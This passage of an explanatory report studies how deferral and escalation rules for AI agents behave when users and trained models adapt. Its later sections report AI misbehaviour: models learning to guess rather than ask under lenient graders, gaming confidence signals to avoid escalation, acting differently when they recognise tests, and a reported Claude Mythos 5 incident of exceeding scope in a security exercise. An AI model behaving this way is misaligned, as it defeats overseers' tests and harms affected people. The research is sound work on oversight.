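The optimal rule has the lowest performative risk. To find it, a developer would have to compare rules that each produce different data, and the developer has data only for rules already tried. Retraining makes an easier comparison. It takes the data produced by the current rule and picks whichever rule would have done best on them:

θ_next = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over cases z drawn from D(θ_now).

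A rule is stable if this procedure returns the same rule. No alternative looks better than a stable rule on the latest data, so the developer has no reason to change it. A stable rule may still be a poor one, because the alternatives would have produced different data. Strategic classification is a special case of this theory, in which D(θ) is the population after everyone has best-responded to the rule, and the optimal rule is the one Jury should publish.

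### When retraining settles down

Suppose an agent gives each request a confidence score on an open-ended scale, and the developer sets the bar θ at the average score, so that the agent asks about requests that score below average. When users learn where the bar is, they word their requests to score higher, and the average becomes 1 + εθ, where ε is how much the average rises when the bar rises by 1. Each time the developer retrains the rule, the bar moves to the latest average.

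If ε is 0.5 and the bar starts at 0, it rises to 1, 1.5 and 1.75, and approaches 2. A bar at 2 would stay there, because the average score would also be 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2. If ε is 1.2, the bar rises to 1, 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keeps growing without limit, because each time users raise their scores by more than the developer raised the bar.

Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this using three quantities:

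- Sensitivity, ε, limits how far the data move when the rule changes by one unit. The measure of movement is the average distance one would have to shift the cases to turn the old distribution into the new one.
- Strong convexity, γ, is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards as the settings change. When γ is large, the data single out one best rule clearly.
- Smoothness, β, limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the settings or the case change.

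If ε is below γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable rule from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that rule by at most εβ/γ. In the bar example, the loss is half the squared distance between a score and the bar, so γ and β are both 1 and ε must be below 1. With ε at 0.5, seven rounds remove more than 99% of the distance. With ε at 0.9, the same reduction takes 44 rounds, or more than three and a half years of monthly retraining.

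For each assumption, Perdomo and colleagues construct a problem that violates only that assumption and on which retraining never converges.

### A stable rule can be the worst one

In the bar example the stable rule is also the optimal one, because the loss depends only on how far the scores are from the bar, but the two can differ. Perdomo and colleagues consider predicting a coin toss when the coin's bias depends partly on the prediction. If the built-in bias and ε are both 0.2, retraining settles on a prediction 0.25 away from even odds, while the optimal prediction is 0.33 away. The more extreme prediction does better because it makes the coin more predictable, but it only reduces the loss from 0.188 to 0.183.

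Perdomo and colleagues also show that the distance between a stable rule and an optimal rule is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the fastest rate at which the loss changes with the case. This limit can be so wide that it excludes no rule. In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) construct problems in which the only stable rule has the highest performative risk of any rule.

In one version of their construction, the setting θ lies between −1 and 1, every case has the value z = 0.75θ, and the loss is 1 − θz + θ²/2. A developer who starts with θ = 1 gets cases at 0.75 and a loss of 0.75. On those cases the best setting is 0.75, with an expected loss of 0.72, so the developer switches. The cases then move to 0.56 and the actual loss is 0.86. The next retraining is also expected to lower the loss, but raises it again. The setting shrinks towards 0 and stays there, where the loss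 is 1, the highest possible.

In this construction γ and β are both 1 and ε is 0.75, so the convergence theorem applies and retraining converges. Miller and colleagues show that the same thing happens whenever ε is between γ/2β and γ/β. The upper limit on the distance between the two rules is 1.5 here, and the actual distance is 1.

The loss in that example was chosen to make this happen, and there is no particular reason to think that deferral rules resemble it. Still, a developer can't assume that a rule works because it has stopped changing. The sign of the problem is that each new rule does worse in use than expected at retraining. A developer can check for this by recording the expected loss before each update and comparing it with the loss once users have had time to respond.

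### A threshold that goes round in circles

Most deferral rules have a sharp cut-off, and the simplest way to score them is to count 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct decision. The convergence theorem doesn't cover this 0–1 loss. A small change in the threshold usually changes no decisions, so the loss is flat rather than strongly convex, and it jumps when the threshold passes a case.

Retraining can also fail to settle when users respond sharply to small changes in the rule, even with a well-behaved loss. An example in *Performative Prediction* can be adapted to agents. Suppose a developer estimates the share of deletion requests that nobody has checked. If the estimate is at least half, the agent asks about all of them, so users start checking and the true share becomes 0. If the estimate is below half, the agent asks about none, so users stop checking and the true share becomes 1. Retraining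 then produces the estimates 1, 0, 1, 0 forever, each off by 1. The best estimate is one half, which is off by one half.

Alkarmi and colleagues worked out the optimal threshold in their one-dimensional example but did not study retraining. The following calculation extends their example to show what retraining can do to an escalation threshold. It uses the earlier case, in which only users with true scores above zero are qualified, users can raise their scores by up to 1, and each deferral incurs a loss of 0.3. The optimal threshold in that case is 1, with a loss of 0.075.

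Suppose the developer doesn't know any of this and just retrains the rule. After each round of responses, the developer uses the latest scores and the correct answer for every case to pick the best threshold from a list spaced 0.01 apart, taking the highest if there is a tie.

The threshold starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 with each retraining until it reaches 0.63. It then drops to 0.37, rises to 0.63 again, and repeats this cycle every 27 retrainings. With finer spacing, the turning points approach 0.625 and 0.375. The average loss over a cycle is 0.13, nearly three-quarters more than the optimum.

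The threshold creeps up because users bunch at it. At a threshold of 0.5, everyone with a true score between −0.5 and 0.5 presents a score of exactly 0.5, and half of them are unqualified. On those data, raising the threshold to 0.51 looks excellent, because the agent would defer on all of these users. But when the developer raises it, they present a score of 0.51 instead.

The drop happens because fewer unqualified users can reach the threshold as it rises, until deferring on the whole bunch no longer seems worthwhile. Meanwhile, the system defers on users with scores between −0.63 and −0.37, whom the classifier would have correctly refused anyway. Nobody presents a score between −0.37 and 0.63, since everyone in that range has moved up. Lowering the threshold to 0.37 therefore seems to avoid these deferrals without causing new mistakes. Once the developer lowers it, some unqualified users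 who couldn't reach the old threshold can reach the new one.

| Threshold in use | Loss in use | Retraining picks | Loss it predicts | Loss once users respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.51 | 0.077 | 0.124 |
| 0.63 | 0.112 | 0.37 | 0.093 | 0.158 |
| 1.00 | 0.075 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

The last row is the most worrying because a developer who started at the optimal threshold would abandon it at the first retraining. At a threshold of 1, no unqualified user can profitably game the rule, so the data contain no mistakes and deferral looks entirely wasteful.

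By the measure in the convergence theorem, the users in this example have a sensitivity of 0.5, the same as in the version of the bar example that converged. Retraining fails to converge here because of the 0–1 loss, not because the users are unusually responsive. No threshold in the example is stable, so more rounds of retraining wouldn't help.

Some of the details depend on the assumptions. A developer who picked the lowest of several equally good thresholds would drop the threshold to 0 each time, with an average loss of about 0.17. The users in this calculation bunch at a single point because they are all equally good at gaming. If their ability varied, the data would be smoother and the cycle might shrink or disappear. Training on several past rounds instead of only the latest might also dampen it. The calculation is a reason to look for cycles in a threshold's history, but it doesn't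 show that real agents have them.

### Mistakes that never reach the record

The calculation favoured the developer in one respect by assuming that the correct answer was known for every case. With selective labels, the developer would have answers only for cases that a person reviewed, so users who avoided review would also avoid detection.

In the example above, at a threshold of 0.63, reviewers see 6.5% of all users. These are all unqualified people whom the classifier would have refused, so the reviewers agree with it every time. More than 9% of the system's decisions are wrong, but all of these mistakes are in cases that reviewers don't see. At the optimal threshold of 1, reviewers handle a quarter of all cases and again never find an error. Their review makes gaming unprofitable, but this benefit doesn't appear in their results, so a manager could reasonably conclude that review is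 useless.

Selective labels cause problems even when nobody is gaming the rule. *To Defer or Not to Defer* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) studies a language model that can either answer a question or send it to a human expert. The model generates 20 answers to each question, and the share that agree serves as its confidence. The model's accuracy at each level of agreement is unknown at the start, and the system can learn it only from questions it defers.

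If the system underrates the model at some level of agreement, it defers, gets labels, and corrects its estimate, but if it overrates the model, it answers without getting labels and may never detect the error. Saketos and colleagues address this by having the system act on a cautious estimate, the lowest accuracy reasonably consistent with the labels so far. The system therefore defers a lot at first and less as labels accumulate.

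They tested this with small Qwen models on mathematics and medical questions. On the medical questions, the share of a model's answers that agreed was a poor measure of confidence. When all 20 answers from the larger of their two main models agreed, the answer was right only 79% of the time. A system that treated the share of agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss on the medical questions as the best version of their method. On the mathematics questions, it did about as well as their basic method.

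But caution at the start doesn't protect a system from users who change later. Suppose a system treats requests with the phrase "I've checked these" as one category, and reviewers find that 95 of the first 100 were fine. With the settings that Saketos and colleagues used, the cautious estimate would be about 75%. That is above 69%, the highest threshold their system uses, so the system would stop deferring on such requests. If the phrase then spread among users who hadn't checked anything, and the share of requests that were fine fell to 60%, the system would get no new labels and its estimate wouldn't change. Their guarantees assume that a given level of confidence means the same thing throughout, and gaming changes what it means. A developer could keep getting labels by sending some requests to review at random.

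With real agents, some of the missing labels arrive later, because many mistakes come to light without a reviewer, such as when a colleague complains that a branch has disappeared. But the labels that do arrive may be wrong. Saketos and colleagues assume that experts always give the correct answer, whereas the paid testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. A developer who treated each approval as proof that an action was safe would teach the agent to stop asking about dangerous actions.

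### When reviewers are busy

Reviewers' time is also limited, so they can't provide every label the system could use. Content moderation is the extreme case. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites 2023 figures for Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer per month.

Platforms typically use two fixed thresholds. They keep posts that score as clearly harmless, remove those that score as clearly harmful, and send the rest to reviewers. Lykouris and Weng identify two weaknesses in this approach. First, some kinds of post have a middling average score but vary little, so a reviewer learns little from checking one, while other kinds look safe on average but include a few very harmful posts. Second, the numbers of posts and available reviewers change over time, so fixed thresholds overload reviewers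 at some hours and leave them idle at others.

Their alternative sends a post to review when the harm that review might prevent outweighs the delay to other posts. They estimate the delay from the number of similar posts already waiting. Under this rule, avoidable loss grows with the square root of how long posts stay relevant, rather than in direct proportion to that time, as it does when a system relies only on its classifier or only on people.

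When a system is still learning, sending a post to review also improves later decisions on similar posts, because the system learns from the label. A rule that evaluates each post on its own doesn't count this benefit, so it collects too few labels. Lykouris and Weng therefore add a separate priority queue for posts whose labels would be particularly informative, and let only one such post wait at a time so that learning doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity. In their simulations, this did better than evaluating each post on its own.

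Saketos and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about queues. Their optimal rule is the familiar cost formula, with the delay to everyone further back in the queue included in the cost of asking. If an error costs 1 and a review costs 0.25, the threshold would be 75% without any waiting. In their main experiment, waiting costs lower it to at most 69%, even when the queue is empty, and it falls further as the queue grows. Once eight questions are waiting, the system can't defer at all.

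This is sensible when users are not adapting, but it gives users who do adapt another way to game the rule. A user who wants to avoid review could send a risky request when the reviewers are busiest, without changing a word of it. Users who exaggerate to get a person's attention make this easier, since they lengthen the queue and lower the threshold for everybody else. Neither paper considers such users. Lykouris and Weng allow the mix of posts to change over time, but assume that the average harm of each type of post stays the same.

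### When adapted data look fine

So far, users' adaptation has mostly hurt the developer, but it can also help, at least for a while. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) model a platform that announces how it learns from its users, who then each decide how to behave.

One of their examples is a video service that sorts users into horror fans, comedy fans, and people who like everything. Suppose a user enjoys most horror films and a few comedies. If they click on everything they enjoy, the service puts them in the "everything" group and fills half their feed with comedies, most of which they dislike. So they stop clicking on comedies, even the ones they would enjoy. The service then shows them almost nothing but horror and gets more clicks than before. Cen and colleagues prove that in this example the service never does worse with a strategic user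 than with a naive one.

This becomes a problem when the service considers a change, such as showing less of the content it has flagged as toxic, much of which is horror. In its records, this user never clicks on comedies, so the service predicts fewer clicks and may drop the idea. But the user would respond to the new algorithm by clicking on comedies again, and total clicks would rise. The prediction is wrong because the records, though accurate, only cover how the user behaved under the old algorithm.

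More generally, Cen and colleagues show that even a tiny change to the algorithm can make the prediction almost as wrong as possible, and that a more flexible model of users doesn't prevent this. These are worst cases, for users whose preferences produce a large error, and the paper doesn't estimate how common such cases are.

Something similar could happen with a coding agent. Users might write "I've checked these" out of habit when they ask it to delete local branches. They usually know which branches are stale and can restore one if they are wrong, so the agent can skip a question with little harm. In the developer's logs, requests with the phrase rarely go wrong. But those logs are a poor guide if the developer then lets the agent delete branches on a shared server. Some users will check more carefully because the stakes are higher, while others will keep typing the phrase without looking.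 The developer can't tell from the logs how many will do each, because users wrote those requests under a different rule. If the developer also uses the logs to train the next model when to ask, the old habits will affect that model too.

### How little anyone has measured

All of this theory depends on the distribution map, which almost nobody has measured. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) surveyed the field's first five years in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* and say they know of no work that has recorded a real map by deploying a series of models and collecting the data that followed. Most experiments take an ordinary dataset, such as one on credit scores, and add an assumed response. Measuring a map is difficult in practice because a developer learns only about the rules they deploy, each trial can be slow and expensive, and the results stop being useful if the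 developer switches to a different type of model.

The Kenya experiment on phone use probably comes closest, since its random payments let the researchers predict how people would respond to untried rules. Miller and colleagues recommend the same general approach of modelling the response first and then choosing the best rule for it. But the Kenyan model greatly overestimated the error of the standard rules, so even a careful experiment may give only rough predictions.

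The lack of data helps explain why so much of the research concerns stability. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that a developer can check whether a rule is stable by retraining it once to see whether it changes. To confirm that the rule is optimal, the developer would have to compare it with every other rule, each tested on the data it produces. They also judge that repeated retraining is practical only when new data are easy to obtain, which usually means simulated. Agent developers are better placed than most because they receive new requests every second, but correct labels for those requests are much scarcer.

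The standard theory also assumes that people know the rule's exact settings. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider this unrealistic in most cases, because users normally see only what a system does. An agent's users will notice how often it asks and which phrases seem to help, so they should respond the same way to two rules that behave identically, even if the settings differ. Some newer convergence results rely on this by requiring the data to change smoothly with a model's outputs rather than its settings. Their condition on the loss is also easier for neural networks to meet. These results may still not cover an agent that suddenly stops asking once a score passes a threshold.

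Users also take time to adapt, and slow adaptation can make an unstable rule look stable. In the bar example, imagine that only a fifth of users adjust to the current bar in each round, while the rest carry on as before. With ε at 0.5, the bar goes from 1 to 1.1 and then 1.19, which looks nearly settled, though it will keep rising towards 2. With ε at 1.2, it goes from 1 to 1.24 and then 1.49, and it will never stop rising. After two or three noisy rounds, a developer could easily mistake one case for the other.

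## How models learn when asking and oversight occur

In the retraining loops described so far, users adapted and the model applied whatever rule the developer gave it. But training also changes the model: it produces many responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more common. If questions score worse than guesses in some kind of situation, the model will learn to ask less often there. This can happen without the model intending to deceive anyone, or even representing the rule internally.

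### When the grader misses mistakes

Suppose a model receives a reward of 1 for success, 0 for a visible failure, and 0.75 for asking. If it guesses with probability p of being right, its average reward is p, so it does better by asking whenever p is below 0.75.

Now suppose half of all wrong guesses look right to the grader. A guess then earns p + 0.5(1 − p), which is more than 0.75 whenever p is above 50%. With a 60% chance of being right, the model earns 0.8 by guessing and 0.75 by asking. Training will therefore push it to guess, although the guess is worth only 0.6 to the user.

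More generally, if the reward for asking is a and the grader accepts a share h of wrong guesses, the model gets more reward on average by asking only when p, its chance of being right, is below (a − h)/(1 − h). In the table, a stays at 0.75 and p is assumed to be spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

| Wrong guesses the grader accepts | Model asks below | Average recorded reward | Average true value |
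|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 0.781 | 0.781 |
| 25% | 67% | 0.792 | 0.778 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.813 | 0.750 |
| 75% | Never asks | 0.875 | 0.500 |

A grader that accepts half of wrong guesses inflates the recorded reward even when the model's behavior doesn't change. A model that kept to the 75% threshold would record 0.797, though its true value is 0.781. Training raises the recorded reward to 0.813 but lowers the true value to 0.750, so a developer who watched only the reward would see an improvement.

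Graders can also make a model ask too often. If the grader catches every mistake but rejects a tenth of the right answers, the threshold rises to about 83%.

The share of mistakes a grader misses, h, will differ between tasks. Automated tests catch a lot of broken code within seconds. But a wrongly deleted branch is noticed when a colleague looks for it, and a training environment may not contain any colleagues. On tasks like that, h could easily exceed 75%, and the model would learn never to ask. It could end up asking when mistakes would be easy to spot and guessing when they would be hard to spot, which is close to the opposite of what its users need.

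### Grading that gives no credit for "I don't know"

Many benchmarks instead use binary grading, where a right answer earns 1 and everything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. In the formula, a is then zero, so the threshold is also zero, and a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues prove a general version of this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). However unsure a model is about what the grader will accept, some answer has a positive chance of earning the point, while abstaining has none.

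They also note that language models acting as judges sometimes accept long answers that are wrong. This further increases the reward for guessing, because the model gets credit for some wrong answers and still gets none for abstaining.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists widely cited benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including SWE-bench, a set of software problems that resembles a coding agent's work. Developers can grade answers differently in training, but they compare models partly by these benchmark scores, so a training change that makes a model guess more will often look like progress. This argument about incentives doesn't establish how far any particular model's threshold has moved.

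There is direct evidence that changing the reward changes the behaviour. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models some credit for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. The size of the credit controlled the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate credit substantially reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. An agent's question differs from "I don't know" because the work continues after the user replies, so the right reward for asking depends on how much the reply helps.

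### Training agents to ask

Rewarding an agent only for its final result seems to be a poor way to teach it to ask. Besides the bonus described earlier for asking about ambiguous requests, Li and colleagues rewarded questions for how much information they obtained. When they removed both rewards, the model asked about only 8.7% of ambiguous queries and 3.5% of clear ones. A plausible reason is that a model's first questions are not very useful, so they earn little reward, and training suppresses them before the model learns to ask better ones.

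The bonus mostly determined when the model asked, and the information reward determined how useful its questions were. Without the bonus, the model asked less often and about twice as many of its questions failed. In some failures, the model wrote a question and then gave a plausible answer itself instead of waiting for the user. In others, it restated the request without asking anything. A developer who counted questions without reading them could easily mistake these for deferrals.

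With better training, agents miss far fewer gaps. *CLEAT* (2026) trained an agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions in the IN3 test set. Across all instructions, it decided correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time. Because this is lower than its score on vague instructions, its score on complete ones must be lower still, so it asked needlessly on more than 16% of them. Other methods with similar asking rates on vague instructions differed a lot in overall accuracy, so a high rate is weak evidence that a model asks at the right times.

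Another approach is to copy a teacher. *AgentAsk* (2025) deals with teams of agents that can question each other when they hand over work. It first trains a controller on examples of a teacher deciding whether, whom and what to ask, so the controller begins with something like the teacher's threshold. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the controller under limits on delay and expense, which push it towards asking less. Because the examples come from logs of failures, they probably make questions look more useful than they would be in ordinary work.

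Untrained models differ widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The same reward may therefore produce different thresholds in different models, at least until training has run for a long time. If a model never asks, reinforcement learning has no questions to reward.

### Rules that read the model's own signals

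A developer could instead leave the decision to a separate rule that checks the model for signs of trouble. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) works out such a rule for a small model that can hand a task to a larger one partway through an answer. The small model escalates to another model rather than a person, but the calculation is the same.

The rule keeps a running estimate of the small model's chance of success. Its evidence comes from each token, or piece of a word, that the model writes. One signal is entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens and low when it strongly favours one. The rule learns from past runs how much more common each signal is in successes than in failures, then updates its odds:

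new odds = old odds × (frequency of the signal in successes ÷ its frequency in failures).

If the estimate starts at 60%, the odds of success are 1.5 to 1. A signal twice as common in successes doubles the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. A signal twice as common in failures then takes the estimate back to 60%.

Shaikh's simplest rule compares handing over now with finishing alone, and escalates at step t when the estimate is below

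q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

Here q is the larger model's chance of being right, γ is the cost of escalating, L is the cost of a wrong answer, κ is the cost of each further step and T is the total number of steps. The first two terms are the threshold q − c_l/c_w from learning to defer. The last term reflects the work the small model saves by stopping early.

This rule ignores the option of waiting for more evidence. In Shaikh's simulation, the threshold was about 83% at the first of 40 steps, while the estimate started at 60%. The rule escalated 68% of tasks, mostly right away, and got 93.4% right. A better rule works backwards from the last step and accounts for the value of waiting. Its threshold stayed between 2% and 8% for most of the answer, then rose to 75% at the end. It escalated 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right at a lower cost.

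The more important result concerns errors in the estimate. If the rule uses the simple threshold above, its expected extra loss is at most

L × the average distance between the estimate and the true chance.

This is because an error does harm only when the estimate and the true chance fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The extra loss from the wrong choice is then L times the distance between the true chance and the threshold, which is smaller than the distance between the true chance and the estimate. With a threshold of 75%, an estimate of 80% and a true chance of 65%, the extra loss is 0.10 × L, within the limit of 0.15 × L.

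The limit is looser at other thresholds because the two actions have different expected losses there. If a developer mistakenly uses a threshold of 50% in Shaikh's example, an error of two percentage points can cause a loss of 0.26 × L.

Average calibration isn't enough to keep this loss low. A rule that used the model's average success rate as its estimate for every task would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which tasks to escalate. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Ignoring useful evidence worsens a rule's score, as does bias.

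Shaikh tested the effect of misleading signals by making some failures in the simulation produce the same signals as successes. With 30% of failures disguised this way, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. A manager who saw only the escalation rate might think the small model had become more capable.

Shaikh then tried the approach on 257 programming tasks with two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The small one solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. By the end of an answer, the running estimate was higher for a randomly chosen success than for a randomly chosen failure 76% of the time (an AUROC of 0.76), compared with 50% for guessing. Escalating 37% of tasks raised the share solved to 74.7%.

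This used about as many tokens as the small model alone, and 30% fewer than waiting for the small model to finish before deciding. But each token from the large model takes several times as much computing as one from the small model, so comparing token counts with the small model alone makes this method look too efficient. The test also used a fixed threshold, so it didn't show whether counting the value of waiting helps with real models.

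Partway through the answers, the difference in entropy between successes and failures disappeared and briefly reversed. Some wrong answers looked confident and some right ones looked uncertain, even though there was no reward for avoiding escalation.

Training could make the problem much worse. Suppose a low-entropy token used to be twice as common in successful answers as in unsuccessful ones, and the small model now receives less reward whenever it hands over a task. Any change that keeps the estimate high will tend to increase its reward, including writing low-entropy tokens whether or not the answer is right. The rule still doubles the estimated odds of success for each of these tokens, so three of them raise the estimate from 60% to 92%, while the true chance remains 60%. In Shaikh's simulation, finishing alone at that point would have an expected loss of at least 0.4, compared with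 0.25 for escalating.

This can happen even if no reward mentions escalation. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* attributes part of models' overconfidence to training on human feedback that rewards confident responses whether or not they are correct. Shaikh proves that the running estimate becomes more accurate with more labelled runs, but the proof assumes that each signal keeps its meaning. A developer would need new labelled runs from the new model after each round of training, because even a thousand old runs could give a precise estimate of a relationship that no longer holds.

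### Whether a model can tell a test from ordinary use

Developers find most problems with an agent's escalation threshold by testing it, which works only if the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use. A model that recognizes a test, which most researchers call evaluation awareness, might behave differently. It could ask before every ambiguous deletion in a test but before far fewer in ordinary use. It could also ask less often in tests if it believes the files are fake.

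*Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from ordinary use. The study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and nine leading models, according to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). The best AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work.

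*EvalDetectBench* ran a similar test with 746 transcripts and 12 models, several released since the first study. After each transcript, the model answered a few questions, such as whether the interaction came from a test suite or a real deployment. AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so the difference between the first study's 0.83 and this 0.89 doesn't measure progress since 2025.

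These scores also depend on details that have little to do with recognising tests. All the models rated real conversations with Claude as more like ordinary use than real conversations with GPT or Gemini models. The identity of the model in the conversation accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. The wording of the question also affected the scores. For transcripts from one set of software problems, GPT-5.4 usually answered that they came from a test when asked about their origin, but almost never answered that the motive was to measure performance when asked about motive.

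A model that distinguished tests from ordinary sessions with an AUROC of 0.89 could recognise about 81% of tests while mistaking about 19% of ordinary sessions for tests, assuming its scores for the two follow bell curves of equal width. If it behaved differently when it recognised a test, it would still show its ordinary behaviour in about 19 of every 100 tests, so a developer who ran enough tests would probably see the problem. But that rate is an average across tests. A developer who relied on one easily recognised benchmark might never see the problem, and the three newest models judged some of the benchmarks to be tests more than 83% of the time.

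Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues asked the models directly, so they treat their results as an upper limit on what models recognise unprompted. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which the researchers could not check.

### Whether it says so, and whether it acts on it

A model that recognises a test may not mention it. Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of the runs in which it schemed. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned being evaluated less than 1% of the time, though their behaviour didn't clearly suggest they were unaware. *EvalDetectBench*, which reviews this work, also cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from mentioning a test in 20% of cases to 80% during training.

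Researchers can look for unspoken recognition with a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) found that a simple yes-or-no probe could distinguish tests from deployment, although nobody had trained the model to make that distinction. This is evidence that the model's internal activity contains the information, but it doesn't establish that the model uses it when deciding what to do.

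Experiments that change the internal activity come closer to answering that. *EvalDetectBench* cites several studies in which strengthening or suppressing the directions associated with test recognition changed how models behaved on safety tests. Recognition can therefore affect behaviour, at least in the models studied, but the size and direction of the effect in current models are less clear.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its newest models, reports a combined measure of whether the model recognizes a test and whether this affects what it does. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model treated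 the situation as a test and this shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

These figures suggest that recognition affects current models' behaviour and that this effect has become more common. But the post rightly criticises Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how behaviour changes. A model could score 6 for asking one extra question or for hiding a serious fault.

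The UK AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a security exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. Newer models behaved better in later assessments. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether they did so because of better training or because they knew they were being tested.

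### How far present methods could detect a problem

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company has missed. Misalignment here means that a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. The argument rests partly on tests of the models' behaviour, and the report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

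METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, had raised this concern in March. In its review of an earlier risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it thought the model might have weakened the results by recognising that it was being tested, and it knew of some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

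METR also reviewed the August report, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions. Reviewers who have only the developer's report can check its reasoning but can't rerun the tests or search for misbehaviour the tests missed.

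If METR's concern that models recognize tests is justified, a good result on Anthropic's tests is fairly weak evidence that a model would stop and ask in a high-stakes situation it did not think was a test. Those situations are rare, so ordinary use provides few cases to compare with the test results.

Everyday deferral is easier to check because a coding agent asks questions thousands of times a day and the developer can count them. Suppose an agent asks about 30% of ambiguous deletions in tests and 25% of similar ones in ordinary use. About 1,250 cases in each setting would usually be enough to detect the difference. Matching the cases is the hard part, because real users supply context that test designers leave out. A difference in asking rates could mean that the model recognises tests, or just that real requests are clearer.

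### How models differ from users

A user who games a deferral rule bears the manipulation cost, but a model bears nothing comparable. The developer pays for the training run, and would usually have paid for it anyway. In the one-dimensional example from strategic classification, no threshold helped once the manipulation cost was low enough, and a rule based on signals shaped by training could fail in the same way. Many training methods do penalise a model for moving far from its starting point, which works a little like a manipulation cost but also discourages changes that would improve the model.

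Users can learn a phrase that games the deferral rule in minutes and pass it on. A deployed model's weights usually stay fixed between updates, so it may learn nothing lasting from a day of permission prompts unless it keeps notes. In training, though, it can go through more tasks than any user will. An update then gives every copy the same new habits at once. A developer who retunes the deferral rule just before an update is fitting it to behaviour that is about to change.

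Identical copies make correction easier. In the Kenya experiment, differences in people's ability to game the scoring rule caused much of the loss of accuracy. If an update makes every copy of a model overestimate its chances by 15 points, the developer can measure this once and raise the threshold to match. If the error is 5 points on tasks with visible mistakes and 40 on the rest, the developer would need to measure the two kinds of task separately.

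Intent separates a user's lie from an honest mistake, so it matters for assigning blame, but it doesn't change the immediate loss from a model's decision. A model that asks only when its confidence is below 50% does the same damage whether it learned that threshold from a lenient grader or is deliberately avoiding questions.

The cause matters more when the developer tries to fix the problem. If a lenient grader lowered the threshold, the model will probably ask too rarely in both tests and ordinary use, and training with a better grader should help. If the model asks properly only when a session looks like a test, ordinary tests will miss the problem, and further training in environments that resemble those tests may mostly teach it to ask there.

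## Designing rules that still work when they are known

Raising the escalation threshold and giving less weight to claims that are easy to fake both make gaming harder. But they also make honest users work harder to satisfy the rule, so developers have reason to look for other remedies. The most obvious is to keep the rule secret.

### Keeping the rule secret

Users who don't know a rule will guess at it from what happened to them and to others. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) mentions an effort to reconstruct the secret method of SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, from data that the public donated. The paper defines the "price of opacity" as the designer's error rate when users have to estimate the rule, minus the error rate when the designer publishes it. If the price is positive, publishing the rule makes it more accurate.

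In the one-dimensional example from strategic classification, users can raise their scores by up to 1. A cut-off of 1 then admits every qualified user and nobody else, provided that users know the cut-off.

Now suppose users think the cut-off is 0.9. Qualified users with lower scores raise them to 0.9, and those between 0.9 and the real cut-off of 1 stay where they are. The designer therefore turns down everyone with a true score between 0 and 1, a quarter of all users, although only 2.5% of users have true scores between the two cut-offs. Overestimating the cut-off does less damage. If users think it is 1.1, only those with true scores between 0 and 0.1 wrongly give up, which is 2.5% of users.

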